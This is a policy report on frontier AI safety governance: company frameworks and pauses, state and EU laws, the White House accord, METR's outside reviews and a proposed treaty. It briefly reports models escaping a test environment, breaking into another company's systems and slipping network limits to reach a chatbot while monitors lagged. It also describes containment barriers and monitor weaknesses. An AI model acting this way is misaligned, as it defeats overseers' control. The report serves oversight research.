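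OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches High, OpenAI does not release it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity and began to monitor all uses of the model that involved tools. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September.

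Reaching the highest threshold therefore did not prevent the release, but it changed what OpenAI had to do first. The weakest point of the procedure is that OpenAI itself judges whether it has reduced the risks "sufficiently". It does sometimes decide that a model is not ready. On 28 September, the day before its annual conference for software developers, it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

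### Who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could sabotage an organisation that relies on them, and for automated research. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", who runs the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and what the company may develop and release. They then share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

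Anthropic's board and the Trust have to approve a risk report only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other developers' models create much of the danger anyway. The Trust may have less power than this suggests, because the founders and employees together can overrule it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the documents for Anthropic's planned share sale.

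At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject the advice. A safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, oversees these decisions. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own thresholds. OpenAI confirmed this power to Delaware's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025.

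Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one needs a safety case, which the company's own governance bodies review before release. That version extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy also cover some internal use, because a model can do damage inside a company before it is released. None of the three frameworks gives anyone outside the company a veto.

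### How promises to pause changed

Early safety frameworks usually specified when the developer would stop development. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and its comparison of the frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists conditions for halting development among their shared features. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or had the safeguards that threshold required.

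Anthropic replaced this rule in February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

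Anthropic still promises to delay development and release if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise does not apply in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

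OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, an AI policy research institute in Oxford, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Both points seem right. Anthropic's old promise would have been most valuable in a close race, when Anthropic now says it probably would not have kept it.

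### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI was the first to pause training, although it had promised less. In July, one of its research models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into another company's systems, and the evidence about Astra came afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error) for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

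Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Under OpenAI's rules, staff should also pause an activity if monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

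The new arrangements failed a month later. On 20 September a model in training, which should have had no internet access, got through a gap in the network settings and sent questions to a public chatbot. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but kept going, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. Nobody did until about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute limit applied to this alert, the run continued after it for about five times as long as allowed.

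Before the run, OpenAI had written a safety case that assumed the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and the second was only partly right, because the logs contained other connections that the monitor had underrated. Having the assumptions in writing made it easier to find out what had failed. But OpenAI's published summary of the safety case does not cover what should happen after an alert, which is when most of the delay occurred.

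OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It put two independent blocks on the route the model had used and decided not to resume training that model. The model's training had already penalised this kind of behaviour, so more of the same training was not an obvious fix. OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to restart. Zinner asks whether outside auditors should see the evidence before a company makes that decision. Neither pause required this.

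During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because models show unexpected behaviour at each new level of capability.

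### Reviews from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, turns these changes into a three-stage procedure: research, use by staff, and release. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence is not good enough.

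During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it does not think it can yet count on a model's training to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access, behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts off the whole cluster. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. Software monitors everything a frontier model does and automatically stops the job if the model reaches the internet.

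OpenAI thinks research needs tighter limits than public use, partly because models used in research have not finished their safety training. Researchers also sometimes run them on a scale few customers would attempt. For example, OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A training run also involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one.

OpenAI considers letting staff use a model a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Safety then depends less on containment and more on the model's own behaviour. Before giving staff access, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions, and replays records of real coding work to see how it would have behaved. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor, since a model that writes out its intention to cheat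 while reasoning is easier to catch. By default, employees who use the company's coding agent must let an automatic reviewer send risky actions back to them.

Models go through further tests before public release, and outsiders also test the most capable ones. After release, OpenAI looks for misuse across many accounts, which can expose an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking requests. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at any stage, but OpenAI does not say that the group checks all of them. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and if colleagues disagree, the group decides.

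OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. There is a delay because computers store their permission to run the model for a short time before checking it again. The system cuts off the model itself, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Output also stops if the control system breaks down.

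In September, however, most of the delay came before anyone decided to stop. The run continued for two and a half hours because staff were unsure what to do, so a halt within 35 seconds would have made little difference. The automatic stop addresses the delay in deciding more directly, provided the monitor recognises the breach.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

In November 2026, Anthropic met one of its own thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, and did not pause. Faster research could bring all the other dangers before anyone is prepared for them. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and AI's contribution to research plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

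The policy defines doubling the rate as making two years' progress in one year. For example, if models normally improve ninefold in a year, and so 81-fold in two, the threshold would be an 81-fold improvement in one year. Anthropic must compare the current pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI helped much. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

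In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version of Anthropic's report. In the example above, that factor would give a 76-fold improvement, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate.

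Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces what happened next through Anthropic's filings for its share sale. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, in its report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that the model itself probably did not meet the threshold. The next day the company said in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

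Acting on a forecast makes sense here because benchmark results show how fast research was going when the company built the models, so a company that waits for them will act late. But outsiders can't assess a forecast they haven't seen. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and Anthropic removed forecasts from METR's published assessment on the grounds that they could help other developers.

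Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to more work on safety. It plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for misconduct by people or AI systems. It also plans outside review of its reports on all this work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had already finished one task on the list, an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, in October, almost three months ahead of schedule.

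The policy does not require Anthropic to slow down at this point unless it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. It also has a strong commercial reason to continue. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic is therefore trying to develop a capability that its safety policy treats as a warning sign.

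### Slowing down together

If no company will pause for long alone, companies could instead pause together. The industry's main body for cooperation on safety, the Frontier Model Forum, has no power to make a member pause. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Members share information about threats and weaknesses, and the forum publishes guidance. The forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, for example, covers ways to limit a model's dangerous abilities, detect misuse, control access and check that these measures work.

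At a staff meeting in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing down.

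To win, the subscribers must prove an agreement. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar conduct by competitors is not enough without facts that suggest they agreed on it. In August, OpenAI paused within days of Anthropic saying it had no need to, which helps the companies' case. American antitrust law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even regulation that would reduce competition.

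An agreement among developers to delay models would be legally riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider the argument that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts could likewise refuse to consider a safety argument from developers who agreed to withhold their best models, even if it was sincere. Agreeing on a common test for dangerous abilities would probably be safer legally, because each company could still decide when to release its models.

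Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. A waiver would let companies discuss the timing of training runs without fear of damages. Companies could also use it as cover to delay products, limit supply or keep out smaller rivals. In November, for *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with shared tests and incident reports, but a court could still find an agreement to pause unlawful.

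Both companies also want governments involved. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A legal requirement would solve the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same law do not need an agreement with each other.

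### Rules that a company can rewrite

Critics of safety frameworks object that a company can change its rules as soon as they become a burden. Anthropic weakened its pause commitment nine months before it met the threshold for faster AI research. OpenAI began to rewrite its framework just as a model approached the highest level in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But changes can also make rules stricter, and OpenAI's changes since August have added monitoring, reviews and limits on training.

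Competition has also proved less of an obstacle than Anthropic's argument implies. OpenAI stopped important parts of its most advanced training for about 25 days in all and remained one of the leading developers, though this is weak evidence about whether it could stop for a year without falling behind.

Publication makes it harder to change a rule quietly. Anthropic posts each version of its policy with the changes marked, so anyone can see what it has dropped. Zinner could follow the company's change of position line by line because securities law penalizes false statements to investors. Rules with a date or a number are the easiest to check. Anyone can see whether Anthropic met a published deadline, but outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI has reduced a risk "sufficiently". Outsiders often need access as well, as with OpenAI's 35-second halt, which only the company can time.

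Governments can make a company's published rules legally binding. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But if a law only holds a company to its own framework, the company can reduce its legal duties by rewriting the framework. Legislators can prevent this by setting minimum requirements that apply whatever the framework says, or by giving decisions about release to someone else. OpenAI's safety committee is a partial example of the second approach. Its members sit on the board of the foundation that controls the company, but OpenAI's managers cannot remove the committee's power to halt a release by editing the Preparedness Framework.

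## Laws, government tests and outside audits for frontier developers

A developer that writes its own safety framework usually also holds most of the evidence about whether it follows that framework. Laws in California, New York and the EU require the largest developers to disclose some of that evidence. The US government also tests models that developers volunteer, and several developers have let outside evaluators examine their work.

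### State and EU laws on frontier models

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
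| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three laws use the amount of computing as a rough measure of danger, because a company can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. This measure becomes less reliable as better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

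Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

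California also requires companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, normally every three months. These summaries do not go to the public. Companies must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's September incident, in which a model in training reached a public chatbot, hurt nobody and might not have required a report.

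New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. It gives developers less time to report incidents than California's law does, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. Neither state requires an outside audit or lets an official block a model before its release.

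The EU's rules are more demanding. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached, or will reach, the computing threshold. The provider must then test the model, including by simulating attacks, and must also reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

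Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs it must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It must give the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, in which it explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become important because few organisations can test frontier models.

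The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Unlike the American states, the Commission can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Its fines are also much larger. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, while California's maximum for a single violation would be a negligible share of that turnover.

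### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration wants one national AI policy instead of separate state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The White House then proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists it as not enacted as of July 2026.

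*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) also mentions a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, which appeared in June in the same week as OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework. An executive order or a draft bill cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to comply with SB 53 unless Congress or a court overrides it. Developers could lose little from a federal law that copied SB 53's duties, but the public would lose more if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them.

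### Voluntary testing under the June order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets national security agencies examine the models most capable of cyberattacks before their release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The signed order cut the review period to 30 days from the 90 proposed in an earlier draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant's account that Trump put off signing the earlier version after pushback from the industry, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI.

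Thirty days is enough to run many automated tests but leaves little time to investigate a surprising result. If the testers found on the 28th day that a model could break into a power company's network, they could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but the developer could legally release the model anyway.

The government did not publish the framework that sets out how the reviews work. Twenty-eight advocacy groups from across the political spectrum asked Trump on 9 September to release it. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted the public to see its standards, requirements and structure. They feared that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights. They also noted that members of Congress needed the details to write a law.

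Testers have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train its model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Those risks don't justify hiding which models qualify for review, who sees the results or what happens when a model does badly. Outsiders need those facts to judge whether a completed review is meaningful.

The testers' independence is also in question. Staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This would bring an administration that has tried to exclude Anthropic from government contracts closer to the people who test Anthropic's models, so even an honest result could look political.

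### The four layers of the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a short White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of "controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

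OpenAI's September incident, when a training run failed to stop automatically, can illustrate the layers of oversight. The automatic stop is an example of the first layer, internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment and keep it from entering other systems. The next layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work, which it could do by triggering a false alert and seeing whether the run ended. An independent auditor or evaluator would then make its own assessment, preferably by repeating the test instead of reading the team's notes. Finally, an independent committee of the board would receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixed the fault.

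Companies have long checked their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee. But financial auditors work to detailed public standards, publish an opinion and answer to a regulator that can punish them. The accord has no equivalent of these, so an AI auditor could approve almost anything.

The accord set no dates, but the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on some with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, the companies committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee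 review compliance by the same day.

This sequence is awkward because companies could hire auditors a month before there are any standards to audit against. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is also no date for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", a term nobody has defined. The published commitments also do not specify what the auditor may see, who pays, whether the findings will be public or, most importantly, who can stop a release. If an auditor found in January that a company's automatic stop still failed one time in ten, the auditor could report it and the committee could demand a repair.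 The company's own rules would determine whether it had to hold back its next model in the meantime.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow. Even so, the accord gives employees and journalists specific promises to check, and a company would find it hard to hide that it had not hired an auditor by January.

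In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its chairman, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). American stockbrokers have such a body, FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, supervises it. An AI version would add little to the accord unless it had similar powers and a government agency supervising it.

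### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic is the fullest outside review so far. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

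METR called its access to Anthropic's research data "unprecedented", as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it relied heavily on what the company showed it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

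METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is running at twice the old rate and the causes add up, it would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the explanation. But it could not directly observe what Anthropic's researchers would have achieved without AI, so the 80 percent estimate is much less certain than the change in benchmark scores.

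### The disagreement over the risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report, which put the acceleration below a factor of two, with a private version of it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that its overall acceleration had exceeded two.

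METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for faster research. It had begun to warn investors before METR's review came out, so the review's influence on that decision is unclear.

SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A prosecutor might ask whether the public version was misleading because it left out the doubt expressed in the private one. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and Anthropic's central estimate was below two, so a case would be hard to win. Without METR's access, nobody outside the company would have known that the two versions differed.

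In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) agreed that the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought Anthropic's February report did not adequately support that conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it to agree. A reviewer that checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the problems in the report, and a company that uses poor reasoning to conclude that one model is safe may be wrong about the next.

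### What the public could not see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The removed material included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

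Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a document explaining how to speed up AI research could help the company's rivals and might bring forward the dangers METR was studying. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. METR adds that much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it, which is when a second group of experts would be most useful.

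Midway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between improving models and making them safe. The check would have tested whether that division matched the company's public emphasis on safety. METR had not reached a conclusion, so readers cannot tell whether the result would have reflected badly on Anthropic or was just difficult to calculate.

METR's independence has limits too. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. In this case it criticised both the redactions and the risk report, which is some evidence that it can resist that pressure.

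The terms of outside reviews vary widely. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model, Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

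Reviewers can also try to break a company's controls. METR and the research group Redwood spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents, as it stood in July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. Reviewers could verify the fixes on a second visit, which the White House accord could require if it defined "remediated" as confirmed by the auditor.

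In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture's independence is harder to establish than METR's, because it has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. Accenture may be able to provide more staff than a non-profit, but it also has more to lose if its report damages Anthropic.

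A government could examine a developer's evidence without being invited. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. Legislators could read the missing evidence in private, without revealing it to rivals. They would still need experts to interpret it, and METR's staff may be among the few people outside the companies who can.

### International pledges

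Governments have promised more cooperation on outside checks, but none of the recent pledges sets up an inspection body. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines and no common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

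Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China. The compact therefore has a better chance than the Paris Call of reaching the countries that matter most, although a text that both the United States and China would accept might be vague.

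### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most far-reaching proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would stop the development of systems smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably share human interests. Developers cannot directly set a model's goals, and current models sometimes lie or cheat despite developers' efforts to stop them. A failure with a superintelligent system could be irreversible and might lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of that unacceptable.

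One country could not solve the problem by pausing alone. A 2025 estimate was that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The people who made this estimate therefore propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stay in place, possibly for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems.

The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. To enforce the limits, governments would find the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory and put any group of more than about 16 H100-type chips (worth around $500,000 in total in 2025) in monitored buildings. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence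 or make compliance impossible to verify.

The main objection is that no government could be sure the others were complying. Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, but small ones are harder to find. Sixteen H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take two years to reach the banned level but only about a week to reach the level that requires approval. A secret project could also spread its work over many sites, each below the limit.

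Better algorithms are a more serious difficulty. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after four years a training run just under the ban's limit could produce a model that would now require about 80 times as much computing. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. Satellites can't detect research ideas, so the group proposes interviews, protection for whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

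That estimate dates from 2025. If METR is right that AI now causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic, a government could need fewer human researchers for a secret project, which would leave fewer people who might talk to an inspector. The AI agents would leave logs, but the government would control the computers that stored them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI would make their proposed treaty less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist. To address doubts about verification, they combine many methods, so that a cheat would have to evade all of them, and accept intrusive inspections at first. Earlier arms control agreements worked without perfect verification because other parties were likely to notice a violation large enough to matter in time to respond. Verification of a halt on superintelligence would have to meet a higher standard because,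 by its supporters' own argument, even one undetected success in building it could be too many.

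## Review of AI research by universities, funders and institutes

Licences, release rules and audits mostly apply to systems that already exist or that a large company has begun to build. Universities and research funders can act earlier, when a project is only a proposal. Suppose a university team wants to train an AI agent to find security flaws in hospital software. The agent could help hospitals fix the flaws, but criminals could also use it to shut hospitals down. Most universities have an ethics board, but the proposal would probably never reach it.

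### Why ethics boards miss most AI research

In the United States, institutional review boards must approve research on people before it starts and can later suspend or end it, under the federal rules reproduced in e-CFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018). These powers apply only if the research has a human subject. A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information, under a definition that *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* dates to 1981. The hospital team studies software, so it has no human subjects. A team that trains a language model on public web pages usually has none either, even if the pages describe millions of people, because the information is not private.

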